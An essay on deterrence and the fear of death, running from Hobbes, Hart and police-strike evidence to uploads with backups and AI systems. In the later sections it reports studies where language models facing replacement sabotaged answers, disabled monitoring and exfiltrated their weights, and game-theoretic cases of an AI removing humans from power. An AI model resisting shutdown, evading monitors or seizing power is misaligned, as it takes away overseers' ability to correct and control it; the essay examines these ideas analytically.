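Hobbes saw that fear of death does not always make people submit. He thought nobody could give up the right to resist someone trying to kill him, since he could gain nothing by doing so. He said the same of chains and prison, partly because a man can't tell whether people who seize him by force mean to kill him. The fear that is supposed to make people obey the law may therefore also make a murderer who expects to hang fight the officers who come for him.

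Hobbes also thought that a state could not survive if anyone but its ruler could offer rewards greater than life or threaten punishments worse than death. The threat of hanging will do little to deter a subject who expects to go to heaven for killing the king. Hobbes was writing about religion, but people risk their lives for much less, and his own list of reasons for fighting includes a word, a smile and a difference of opinion.

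### Hart's minimum content of natural law

Hart agreed that human vulnerability explains a good deal about law, but he gave it a different role. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he assumed that people want to survive and argued that, given some obvious facts about them, any lasting legal system must have certain rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law. People can easily hurt one another, so they need rules against violence. They are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so nobody can dominate the rest for long without help, and everybody has a reason to accept a compromise. Food and shelter are scarce, so people need some rules about property.

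These facts could have been different. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind. In his 1958 article, Hart imagined people who were invulnerable "like giant land crabs" and could extract food from the air. Such people would not need rules against violence or theft. A mind with good backups might be partly in their position.

Hart argued that vulnerability is a reason to have a rule against killing, which is different from a reason to obey it. A woman may be glad that the law forbids her neighbours to kill her, but not kill them because she is fond of them or because the idea never occurs to her. Hart thought that some people obey the law because they calculate that they will benefit, some because they care about others, and some because they respect the rules for their own sake. He wanted penalties "not as the normal motive for obedience" but as a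 guarantee that people who obey willingly will not lose out to those who cheat.

He also thought coercion would be impossible unless enough people cooperated voluntarily. A tyrant can frighten his subjects with soldiers, and he can frighten the soldiers with a secret police, but he can't personally frighten everyone in the secret police. Some of them have to serve him for pay, or out of loyalty or habit.

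Hart named two kinds of beings on whom law would not work. The first was devils, who would make rules impossible because they were willing to destroy others at any cost to themselves. The second was giants, a few people so much more powerful than the rest that nobody could punish them. The weak would have to submit to them on the best terms they could get.

### The deterrence calculation

The usual way to describe deterrence is that a threat stops an offender when

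p × L > G

where p is the chance of punishment, L is how much the offender would lose by it and G is what he would gain from the crime. Suppose a burglar would gain 10, has a 2% chance of punishment and would count the punishment as a loss of 1,000. His expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than 10, so he stays at home. If p were below 0.01, or L below 500, he would go out and burgle.

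The formula has no term for death. L can include prison, a fine, the loss of a job or his mother's disappointment. A threat of execution makes L large only for someone who values staying alive. If the burglar put the value of the rest of his life at 100, a 2% chance of execution would count as a loss of only 2, and he would ignore it. He might stay at home, though, if he valued his mother's good opinion at 1,000.

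The formula also treats certainty and severity as interchangeable, since doubling p has the same effect as doubling L. If offenders behaved this way, a government could dismiss most of its police and deter just as much burglary by punishing the few burglars it caught far more severely. Durlauf and Nagin study this choice with a formal model that holds p times the length of the sentence constant and compares the costs of policing and prison for different combinations.

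A longer sentence may not increase L by much. Suppose an offender counts his first year in prison as a loss of 100 and each later year as nine tenths of the one before. Ten years then count as a loss of 651 and twenty years as 878. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty raises his expected loss by only 35%, while doubling the chance of punishment would double it.

The risk an offender perceives also matters, and it may be very different from the real one. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that is right, the burglar facing a 2% risk would ignore a threat that should have stopped him. But the threshold can't apply to every kind of risk, because hardly anyone would board a plane that had a 2% chance of crashing.

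### Certainty, severity and execution

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin regards five studies of the threat of prison as convincing. In the first, a randomized trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay if they faced an imminent threat of jail, even a short stay. In the second, Californians who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence had an arrest rate about 20% lower than similar people who did not. The other three found no clear effect. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, did not noticeably reduce it. In Florida, offending did not drop detectably at 18, when penalties rise sharply. In a national survey, young men's estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood, but their behaviour showed no convincing change.

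The evidence on policing is stronger. In one randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One explanation is that much of what an offender loses is lost at the arrest itself, when family, friends and employers find out. If so, fear of the law is partly the desire for approval that Byrnes describes.

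These results don't show that penalties are unimportant. The people who paid their fines did so to avoid jail. Most of the research also concerns small changes to sentences that are already long, and no government is going to stop punishing robbery to test the effect. Effects also range from none to "seemingly very large", according to Nagin's 2013 review, quoted in the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*.

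If fear of death were the main thing keeping people from murder, the threat of execution should deter them better than the threat of prison. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American research on whether it does. Some researchers had concluded that executions save many lives, some that they increase murder, and others that they make no difference. The report concluded that none of this research was informative about the death penalty's effect on murder. The studies did not account for the prison sentences that murderers would otherwise receive, and nobody knew how potential murderers judged their chances of execution.

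Only 15% of the people American courts have sentenced to death since 1976 have been executed. Suppose a man counts execution as a loss of 1,000 and life in prison as a loss of 800. Even if he were certain to be sentenced to death, and took his chance of execution to be 15%, his expected loss would be 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.85 × 800 = 830. That is only 30 more than his loss from life in prison.

Tyler treats the failure to find a deterrent effect as strong evidence that there is none, an inference the National Research Council warned against. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, 88% of leading American criminologists did not believe that the death penalty deters murder, but their opinion can't make up for the missing evidence. The Center also reports that murder rates have not followed any consistent pattern in states that abolished the penalty, which at least shows that a legal system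 can do without it.

### When the police stop work

On 7 October 1969, Montreal's 3,800 police officers walked out over pay. Time reported that thieves robbed six banks and looted more than 100 shops. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* lists seven bank robberies, over 30 armed hold-ups and over 450 break-ins. Taxi drivers angry about a limousine company's monopoly at the airport led a crowd to its garage, where people set fire to buses and someone shot a provincial policeman dead. In the suburbs, a doctor killed a burglar in his home.

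Hobbes would have expected the disorder, but most of the city behaved well. Time blamed a fairly small group for most of the damage and said that ordinary citizens did little worse than run red lights. Even if 10,000 of Montreal's more than one million inhabitants had robbed or looted, which is far more than either account suggests, about 99% would have taken no part.

The strike was not a clean test of life without law, however. The Canadian Encyclopedia notes that provincial police, Mounties and soldiers were on duty, and that the city already had bombings, frequent bank robberies and the highest homicide rate in Canada. The disorder also lasted only about 16 hours, and anyone considering murder knew that detectives would soon be back at work. Most people in Montreal evidently didn't need to see a policeman to behave, but some may have needed to know that the police would return.

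To end the strike, Quebec passed an emergency law ordering the police back to work by midnight, with fines of up to $100 a day, about three days' pay at the salary the city had offered them. They began to return soon after midnight. The threat of a fine, or perhaps respect for the law, was enough to bring them back, although there were few other police to force them.

Denmark lost its police for longer after German soldiers arrested the entire force in September 1944. Nagin cites an account in which robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is nearby, changed less.

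Police strikes in Brazil have been much deadlier than the one in Montreal. In an extreme case, a 2020 strike in the state of Ceará raised homicides by an estimated 110% to 250%, according to *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022). Cardoso and Resende put the average effect of Brazilian police strikes at 16% across 3,597 municipalities, though their data cover longer periods and larger areas, which would dilute the effect of a short strike. Mancha estimates that daily homicides rose by 45%, and that almost all the additional victims were men.

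Many of those victims had enemies already. Mancha found that in neighbourhoods gangs were fighting over, suspected gang members accounted for 70% of the deaths in the first days of a strike. These men were in more danger of dying with the police away, yet they fought more. So a simple fear of death can't have been what had held them back. Fear may even have made the violence worse, since each gang had reason to attack before its rivals did, as Hobbes expected of people without a government.

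### Legitimacy and self-control

Tyler, a social psychologist at Yale, thinks that respect for authority restrains people more than fear does. In his review, he accepts that deterrence works but calls its effects weak. In one study of drug laws, the perceived risk of drug use explained only about 5% of the variation in how much people used. According to Tyler, it matters more whether people consider an authority legitimate, meaning entitled to make rules that they ought to obey. This depends largely on whether the police and courts treat them fairly, for example by letting them state their case and explaining decisions. In one experiment, crime fell and people's opinion of the police improved when officers trained to behave this way concentrated on high-crime areas.

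Tyler is defending a theory he has worked on for decades, and the 5% figure is easy to misread. If everyone believed that murderers were always arrested, differences in perceived risk would explain none of the variation in murder, even though the threat of arrest might be preventing many murders. But his main claim fits with Hart's view that slaves whom the law does not protect would have no reason to obey it except fear. Legal systems that treat people better need to rely less on fear to get them to obey.

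History also counts against the idea that terror keeps people peaceful. Baldwin (2021), in *Command and Persuade*, reports that Europe's homicide rate fell from about 100 per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to about 1 by the early twentieth century. Later in this period, governments gave up torture and executed fewer people. Today a fine is the most common punishment in most countries outside the United States and the former Eastern bloc. If people had refrained from killing mainly because they feared execution, murder should have become more common as punishment became milder.

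Baldwin gives two explanations. Governments became much better at catching offenders, so they no longer had to punish them so cruelly. People also learned to control themselves. His example is motorists, who drive heavy cars past one another at high speed, usually with inches to spare and no policeman in sight. We can't tell from the long decline in homicide how much each change contributed, but neither depends on a greater fear of death.

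### Offenders who are willing to die

Terrorists are an obvious example of people who may not respond to threats. Tyler concludes that calculations of cost and benefit are not usually the main reason people join terrorist groups, and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to stop them. A sense of injustice seems to matter more. He acknowledges that the research is not well developed. It also provides little evidence about terrorists who plan to die, since many terrorists hope to survive.

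For someone who means to die in his attack, a threat to execute him adds nothing to L, what he stands to lose. The police can still reduce what he expects to gain. If a successful attack is worth 10 to him, guards and locked doors that cut his chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1 reduce his expected gain from 9 to 1. If he also counted his family's disgrace as a certain loss of 2, that loss would now outweigh the gain, and he would give up the plan. A person who doesn't fear death can still have a lot to lose, since he may also care about his comrades or his cause.

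People who don't care whether they live are few and no stronger than anyone else, so societies can survive them. A city could not cope if most of its citizens were like Hart's devils.

### How much each motive contributes

Nobody has measured what share of obedience comes from each motive, and people often have several at once. A shopkeeper may pay his taxes because he thinks he should, because he always has and because he is afraid of an audit. Still, conscience, habit and ordinary concern for other people seem to account for most obedience, especially to laws against killing. Fear of arrest and of penalties short of death restrains fewer people, but they include robbers and gang members who can do enormous harm. Nobody has managed to measure any additional effect from the fear of execution.

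The argument from the parking fine could hold even if people rarely think about death, but its last step is wrong. Enforcing the fine ultimately depends on other people's ability to control a man's property and body, whether or not he is afraid. A court can take the money from his bank account. Four officers can carry a fearless drunk to a cell, where he can't hit anyone even if he doesn't mind being there.

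Fear makes arrests far easier. Most suspects come quietly because they do not want to be hurt, and a police force that had to overpower every one of them would need many more officers. But the drunk shows that force can work without fear if the people using it are stronger than the person they are trying to hold.

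## Whether punishment could bind an upload or an AI

A few police officers can restrain a person because he is in only one place. An upload could have copies running in several cities, and arresting one would not stop the others. But at first, uploads would be easier to threaten than other engineered minds, because each would start with an ordinary person's fear of death.

### An upload with a backup

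Hanson expected uploads to save copies of themselves, so that anyone who lost a brain and body could have the latest copy installed in new ones. Suppose a burglar would gain 10 from a crime and counts his own death as a loss of 1,000. While he has only a human body, any chance of execution above 1% keeps him at home. Then he becomes an upload and saves a backup every night. If the state executes him, his sister starts up last night's backup, and he loses a day's memories, which he counts as a loss of 3. The chance of punishment can't be higher than 1, so the most he can expect to lose is

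p × L = 1 × 3 = 3

This is less than the 10 he gains, so he would still burgle even if the police caught every burglar and the courts executed them all.

Taking back what he stole would work better, because it reduces his gain. But a court can't always do this. For example, it can't take back what a man gained by killing a rival out of jealousy.

The rival may also have a backup. On the Extropians list, Bradbury (2001), in *Terrorism in the age of uploading*, discussed the idea that a suicide bomber whose victims all had backups would be guilty only of property damage. He thought dying would be like forgetting the last three days after a bump on the head, and no worse than a flat tyre. Terrorists would have to destroy the backups as well. If everybody had a backup, murder would do less harm and the law could use a weaker deterrent. A mixed society would be more dangerous, because an upload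 who shot an ordinary human would end the victim's life while risking only a day of his own memories.

All this assumes that the upload regards the backup as himself. Another subscriber, Michael Dickey, objected that his backup would only be a copy, and that his consciousness would end when he died. An upload who agreed with Dickey would still count execution as a loss of 1,000. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

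An upload's instincts may also conflict with his beliefs. Even if he were sure that his backup would be him, he might still panic at the sight of a gun, like the person sitting on Byrnes's boxed spider. The first uploads would therefore probably be easier to deter than the calculation suggests.

### Threatening all the copies

Hanson replied to Bostrom in 1996 that people could kill an AI's kin as well as the AI. For an upload, this would mean deleting every copy, which would bring the loss back up to 1,000 if the police could find them all. Suppose they have an independent 90% chance of finding each hidden backup. If the burglar has 20 backups, the chance of finding all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. His expected loss is more than 120, so he doesn't burgle. If he has 50, the chance falls to about 0.5%. His expected loss is then about 8, with 5 from the risk of losing everything and 3 from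 the lost day, so he burgles again.

The threat is also unjust. One of the copies may have separated from the burglar ten years ago and now teach piano, knowing nothing about the crime. Once the police come for her, she has nothing more to lose by fighting them, so the threat could drive a thousand harmless people to break the law.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson had suggested a milder rule, under which the law would hold all copies responsible for what any of them did and fine them where possible. Families of copies could then buy insurance against one another's crimes. Lenders could similarly refuse to lend to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted.

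Suppose a court fines each of 1,000 copies 1 unit for the burglary. A burglar who cares only about himself counts this as a loss of 1, even less than the lost day, while one who cares about every copy as much as himself counts it as 1,000. The fine therefore deters him directly only if he cares about his copies. But the other copies have a reason to stop him either way, and they know how he thinks better than any detective does. Insurance against the fine would weaken that reason, unless the insurer charged more to families of copies that didn't monitor their members.

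A burglar could also make a copy of himself in the morning that expects to delete itself by evening whatever happens. Executing that copy would deprive it of only a few hours. The law would do better to punish the burglar who made it, as it already punishes people who hire thieves.

### Prison and changes to an offender's values

A court could send an upload to prison instead. Hanson estimated that very small uploads might run about 260 times as fast as a human brain, and at that speed an upload would live through a ten-year sentence in two weeks. The sentence would deter the burglar only if he cared about what the imprisoned copy would go through. If he planned to delete that copy afterwards and start again from a backup, he might think of the ten years as something that would happen to somebody else.

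Hanson also pointed out that someone could torture an upload without leaving any physical evidence. A cruel state, or a gang that had stolen a copy, could therefore threaten uploads with something worse than death. Hobbes thought no state could survive if anyone but its ruler could make such threats.

A court could also alter the burglar so that he no longer wants to steal. This would prevent a second burglary even if he feared nothing, provided that the court altered his backups too. Whether the threat of alteration would deter the first burglary depends on how he feels about his own character. A father might dread losing his love for his daughter more than he dreads dying. But a man who is ashamed of his temper might be glad to lose it, so the threat would not deter him from hitting someone.

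Changing an offender's values is probably the most effective of these measures, and the easiest to abuse, because a government could use the same method to make journalists loyal to it.

### How uploads could lose their fear of death

The fear that makes early uploads easy to threaten might not last. Hanson imagined an upload deciding whether to make a copy that could earn a great deal but would most likely run out of money and lose its brain and body. Many people would refuse because they would see that loss as the copy's death. Others would compare it to forgetting a party because they were drunk. He expected selection to favour the second attitude.

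Suppose one such copy in ten earns enough to pay for 20 new ones, and the other nine fail. A group of 100 uploads who dread death refuse the gamble and remain 100. In a second group of 100, all take the gamble, 90 fail, and the ten who succeed pay for 200 replacements. After ten rounds, the second group has 102,400 uploads and the first still has 100. More than 99.9% of the uploads now see a copy's death as a lost evening, although nobody has changed their mind.

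Selection would leave these uploads with a strong concern for their lineage, because a lineage whose members didn't mind losing all its copies and money would soon die out. A heavy fine would therefore still worry them. Hanson also expected uploads to give up whatever did not contribute to long-term productivity, eventually including having children. They might give up unprofitable kindness to strangers too. But one dishonest copy could ruin the credit of a million others, so selection might make uploads more honest than people are.

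Shulman thought this process could go much further and produce what he called superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He began with the commercial advantage of copying workers at their best. A company could save a lawyer as an upload when she is sharpest, start a copy for each short job, and delete it an hour later. He thought this might multiply output several times, but it would work only if the copies did not mind being deleted. Lawyers who did mind would cost more per contract and, in a fully competitive market, might soon be unable to pay for the computers they ran on.

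He then considered two countries that can each destroy the other with a first strike. The victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If the attackers are self-concerned, each faces a 90% chance of death and so has an excellent reason to stay at peace. If they are a superorganism, losing 90% of their members is no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, and they can use captured hardware to replace the members they lost.

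In 1994, Hanson said that uploaded soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, but he treated this only as another case of labour getting cheaper. Shulman's example shows how it could also undermine deterrence, which Hanson relied on in 1996 to restrain armed nations. In the example, the retaliation comes exactly as threatened, but the attacker doesn't mind. The threat could still work if it put the group's archives or aims at risk.

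Uploads might also remove the fear on purpose. Shulman supposed that an upload, A, makes two copies, B and C, and cares about them equally. If B could give up 1 unit so that C would gain 3, A would want B to do it, but B might refuse. A therefore has a reason to alter B and C beforehand so that they care about each other as much as she cares about them. She could do this even if she at first cared only about her own future selves and not about other copies of herself.

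When Emlyn asked on the Extropians list in May 2001 why anyone would want to overcome the drive for self-preservation, Bradbury gave a more philosophical reason. He said that someone who met a far superior mind would have to justify continuing to use matter and energy that it could use better. Sandberg (2001) replied that value can't be measured on a single scale, and that a superintelligence and a human together are worth more than either alone. He thought minds that disagree about value should leave one another free to pursue it, which includes a right to go on existing. Sandberg's answer seems right, but an upload convinced by Bradbury's argument could delete the drive.

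Edits made for more ordinary reasons might do more harm. An upload who couldn't sleep might turn down his anxiety. On Byrnes's account, bodily arousal drives sympathy and pride as well as fear, so the edit could also weaken his scruples. He probably wouldn't agree to a single edit that made him callous, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse the murder pill. But if each of 20 small edits took away 5% of his remaining reluctance to hurt people, he would end up with only about 36% of it, and he would have judged each new edit with weaker scruples than the last.

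Hanson thought Shulman had exaggerated. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that it is hard to keep values the same across a large group, because copies adapt to their different jobs and their values drift apart. The group can prevent this by constantly replacing them with fresh copies, but it then loses what they have learned. He also thought that ordinary property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits. Before making a copy, an upload could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself.

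Hanson is probably right that groups of uploads would not all merge into a single superorganism, since loyalty has usually been strongest in small groups. But his alternative depends on copies that will die when their money runs out. He admitted that there would be some selection for copies that accept this peacefully, though much less than Shulman expected. Such copies might not be deterred by the threat of execution, even if they weren't part of a superorganism.

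Copying uploads could also help enforce the law. Shulman suggested that a government might thoroughly test one trustworthy upload and copy it until there was a police officer for every resident, regularly replacing each officer with a fresh copy of the original so that none became corrupt. If these officers could stop most crimes in progress, they would have little need to deter crime through fear of punishment. Shulman noted that the same force could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

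### Why an AI might resist being switched off

An AI built from scratch has no instinctive fear of death, but almost any AI has a reason to stay in operation, because doing so helps it achieve its other goals. Salib and Goldstein (2026) conclude that a rational AI would for this reason resist being shut down or having its goal erased. They cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their monitoring, and copied what they believed were their own weights to outside servers.

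How much such an AI loses from a shutdown depends on what happens to its goal afterwards. Suppose it wants paperclips and expects to make 1,000,000. If nobody else would make any, the shutdown is a loss of 1,000,000. If a successor with the same goal would make 990,000, because the changeover takes a few days, the loss is only 10,000. If the successor would make 1,200,000, the AI should prefer to be shut down. People do not usually accept death because a replacement would do their job better, so the AI's motive for avoiding shutdown differs from the fear of death even when it leads to the same behaviour.

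Deleting one copy of an AI would therefore deter the others very little. Salib and Goldstein note that if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate, they may be best described as a single actor. Deleting one would then be like confiscating one of a delivery company's vans. Rewriting the goal in every copy or seizing the steel would be a much more serious threat.

Deterring an AI by threatening its goal becomes absurd if the goal is good. Suppose an AI wants only to cure people of malaria and steals drugs to do it. Only a threat to leave patients uncured would deter it, and no decent court would carry out that threat.

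We can't tell from the two studies whether the models acted to preserve themselves or their goals, because the replacements had different goals. Researchers could test this by telling a model that its replacement will share its goal and do the work equally well. If the model still resisted, it might have picked up something like an attachment to itself from human writing, and deletion would then be a real threat to it.

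Some goals give an AI almost nothing that punishment could threaten. Suppose an AI wants only to have a tax return filed by Friday. On Thursday, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would miss the deadline. By Saturday, it has no such reason and would not resist. If it forges a signature on Thursday and the trial takes place in March, the punishment can't deter it, because L is 0 and p × L can't exceed what it gains, whatever the value of p. Its makers would have to catch the forgery before the return was sent.

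A formal result suggests that even a machine with a lasting goal need not want to survive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Its probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.98, Martin and his colleagues interpret the missing 0.02 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die and observe nothing. A dead agent gets no more rewards, so being dead is always worth 0.

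Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.3 at each of the next ten steps if it lives. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so it avoids death. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent tries to die. The subtraction would not affect the choices of an agent that could not die, because every option would lose the same amount. A programmer might think the subtraction only moves the zero point of the reward scale, but it would also make the threat of execution encourage the behavior it was meant to deter.

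They also prove that the longer the agent has lived, the more confident it becomes that it will survive. A threat of death might therefore deter an old agent less than a young one, even if the agent's rewards were positive.

The result shows that a designer can't assume that every machine with a goal wants to go on living, or that shutdown is a punishment for all of them. We can't infer from it how Claude feels about being switched off, if it feels anything, because no computer could run AIXI and a language model that has finished training is not adding up rewards as it works.

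### Punishing an AI in court

In 2015, Swiss police seized a computer program that had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport in an online market. Its owners had given it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend there, and its purchases went on display in an art gallery. The police later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use this case to ask what the law should do when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it and nobody is clearly to blame. This could happen if, for example, volunteers around the world had written the program, or if it had started out buying things for student rooms and learned about Ecstasy from its customers.

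They argue that punishing an AI makes more sense than it first appears to. The law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own, when faulty procedures cause serious harm. Convicting an AI could publicly condemn what it did. It could also deter people from building similar machines, because they wouldn't want a court to delete an expensive product. This deterrence works on the humans, so the AI doesn't need to fear deletion.

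Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject the proposal, because it would require radical changes to the law and might have serious drawbacks, such as confusion about what guilt means or a gradual extension of rights to machines. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, and perhaps wider liability for damages, would do nearly as much good. In later work, they propose that each AI have a responsible person, named in advance, who would be liable for its crimes.

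So far, officials have acted much as they recommend. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, official inquiries concentrated on companies rather than on the agents. This is sensible while there is a company to investigate, because a company has money to lose and its managers have careers and can go to prison. This approach is harder when nobody is supervising the agents. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires AI agents instead of staff, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them to do market research, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. The agents have no legal personhood, and if they break the law, it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for what they did on their own. A fine on the founder also would not control an AI that had already escaped from him.

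The public may want to see the machine itself suffer. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the small amount of research on this. In one set of studies, people said they wanted to punish AIs that had caused harm, but doubted that punishment would deter the AIs. Most were also unwilling to give AIs any property or independence, which the researchers thought an AI would need before anyone could punish it. In another experiment, people who discovered that a computer had cheated them when dividing money gave up part of their own share to reduce the computer's. They later recognized that money meant nothing to it. The wish to retaliate evolved because it worked on other people, and people evidently feel it even toward a target that has nothing to lose.

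### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs whose goals conflict with ours the property that the public would refuse them. Their argument starts from a game between humans and an AI that is roughly as capable as people. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, while the AI can attack by permanently removing humans from power.

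| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between humans and the AI, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down however well it behaves.

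A law against deleting AIs might help, but not reliably. Suppose that under such a law humans still make the AI work for them, and it gets 1,500 by obeying while they get 3,500. The AI prefers obeying to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But suppose a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. That is too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000, as preventing war would require. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect a law that only took something away from them.

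Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without courts, each side does better by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings 2 and an honest exchange brings 3. A successful attack brings 5,000 but ends the game, while the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has 5,001.

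Property would also let ordinary deterrence work. If an AI owns computing time it values at 1,000, and a court would seize half of it for a crime, a 5% chance of conviction is an expected loss of 25. That would outweigh a gain of 10 from the crime. Having backups would not change this, because a restored copy would be poorer too.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because it requires a very patient AI. Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for earlier rewards, and say that including one would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But for an impatient player, no number of trades is enough. If d is again the weight a player puts on the next round, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). At d = 0.999 this is 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Trading beats a successful attack only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, even a perfectly patient AI would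 fall below that threshold if it saw more than about a 20% chance each year that trade would end, perhaps because a new government might abolish its rights.

Mutual attack also remains stable. An AI that is sure humans will attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in all. The AI should choose it only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If trade is worth just 5,001, that chance has to be below about one in a thousand. The proposal therefore depends on trust as much as on profit, and laws that legislators can repeal are a weak basis for that trust.

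Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the scheme would fail if humans had nothing left to sell that AIs wanted to buy. They hope that comparative advantage will prevent this, but horses also had a comparative advantage when cars replaced them. They also limit the argument to AIs that a war with humans would put at real risk. The rights would mean little to the AI that only wants a tax return filed, since it has no use for wages. Property would be most useful to an AI whose goal never ends, but that kind of AI would also have the most use for other people's land and sunlight.

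The evidence from human history is real, but it does not transfer easily to an AI without social instincts. In one randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade a mixture of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They may have wanted to protect their money. They may also have begun to think of Palestinians as people with ordinary worries about their savings, and an AI without social instincts would not have that second reason.

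Property rights would still be an improvement for an AI that was patient, expected to live alongside people for a long time and could not easily defeat them, but these rights would not make it safe to build an AI that did not meet all three conditions.

### AIs that obey the law

Deterrence would be unnecessary if an AI refused to break the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. They compare this with the law on human employees. A driver who runs over a competitor on his boss's orders is still legally responsible, and so is the boss.

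*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers building AIs that take what Hart called the internal point of view, accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of obeying only to avoid sanctions. An AI with this motive would be just as law-abiding with 50 backups as with none, regardless of whether its rewards were positive or negative.

Such an AI would need to know which laws apply to it, though. AIs have no legal duties under present law, so one that read the statutes literally might conclude that nothing it did was illegal. Its makers could tell it to avoid anything that would be illegal for a human to do, which is the comparison *Superintelligence and Law* uses. But *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them and harmful at superhuman speed or scale. For example, anyone may write to a senator about electricity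 prices, but an AI that sent her ten million different letters in an afternoon would stop her from hearing from anyone else.

The proposal also moves the difficulty from the courts to the AI's makers, who have to give it a respect for law that holds when nobody is watching. They would face the same problems as with any other moral motive, including the possibility that the AI learns only to look law-abiding. But law has an advantage over sympathy as something to build in, because it is written down, judges have applied it to millions of cases, and people can correct it without altering the AI.

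That last advantage could become a danger. An AI that obeyed every law and wanted more electricity could campaign for a law that gave it priority over hospitals for power. Its makers could forbid it to influence legislation, but they would have to decide what counts as influence. A government that relies on an AI for advice about the power grid will probably also ask it what the law should be.

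## Whether minds without fear, revenge or self-interest would be safer

A mind that does not fear punishment is hard for the law to restrain, but fear also makes people dangerous. A frightened man may shoot a stranger who is only reaching for his phone. A designer could leave fear, vengefulness and selfishness out of a mind in the hope that it would be safer to live with than a person.

### Retaliation as an instinct and as a plan

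Yudkowsky argued in detail that such minds would be safer in "Beyond Anthropomorphism", a chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In his main example, somebody punches an AI in the nose. A human's fists would clench before he had thought about it. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI might notice only that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there again. Once it knew more about people, it might work out that the attacker had meant to hurt it and ask him to stop wanting to. It would take much longer to think of punching back, since that seems only to hurt a human as well.

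An AI without an instinct for revenge would see the point of retaliating only if it knew that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans can retaliate without knowing this, because natural selection gave them the urge to do it. Yudkowsky argues that such an urge is a complicated mechanism that evolution built piece by piece, and that it won't appear in a computer program by accident.

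He expected readers to object that a clever AI would see how useful retaliation was and give itself the instinct. He answered that it would gain almost nothing. Human neurons fire about 200 times a second, too slowly for anyone to reason about a punch before responding. A processor that takes two billion steps a second could work out each time whether hitting back served its goals. An instinct might save a millisecond, but would sometimes make the AI hit back when doing so defeated its goals. The AI would therefore treat retaliation as a plan and use it only when it was useful. Unlike the father who kills his daughter's murderer, it would not take revenge when there was nothing left to deter.

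This overlooks one advantage of a bad temper, which is that it makes other people careful. If people know that an AI always weighs the consequences before retaliating, they can safely attack it whenever retaliation would do the AI more harm than good. An AI that often dealt with bullies might therefore have a reason to commit itself in advance to retaliating, which would look a lot like the human instinct for revenge.

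### Selfishness

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals centre on themselves, but an AI's goals need not have a centre. He thinks a young AI asked about its own welfare would reply, "The welfare of what?" It would still look after its hardware because it needed the hardware for its work, much as a writer looks after her computer. It could also protect a broken toe without feeling pain, by working out that more damage would make it harder to cross rooms.

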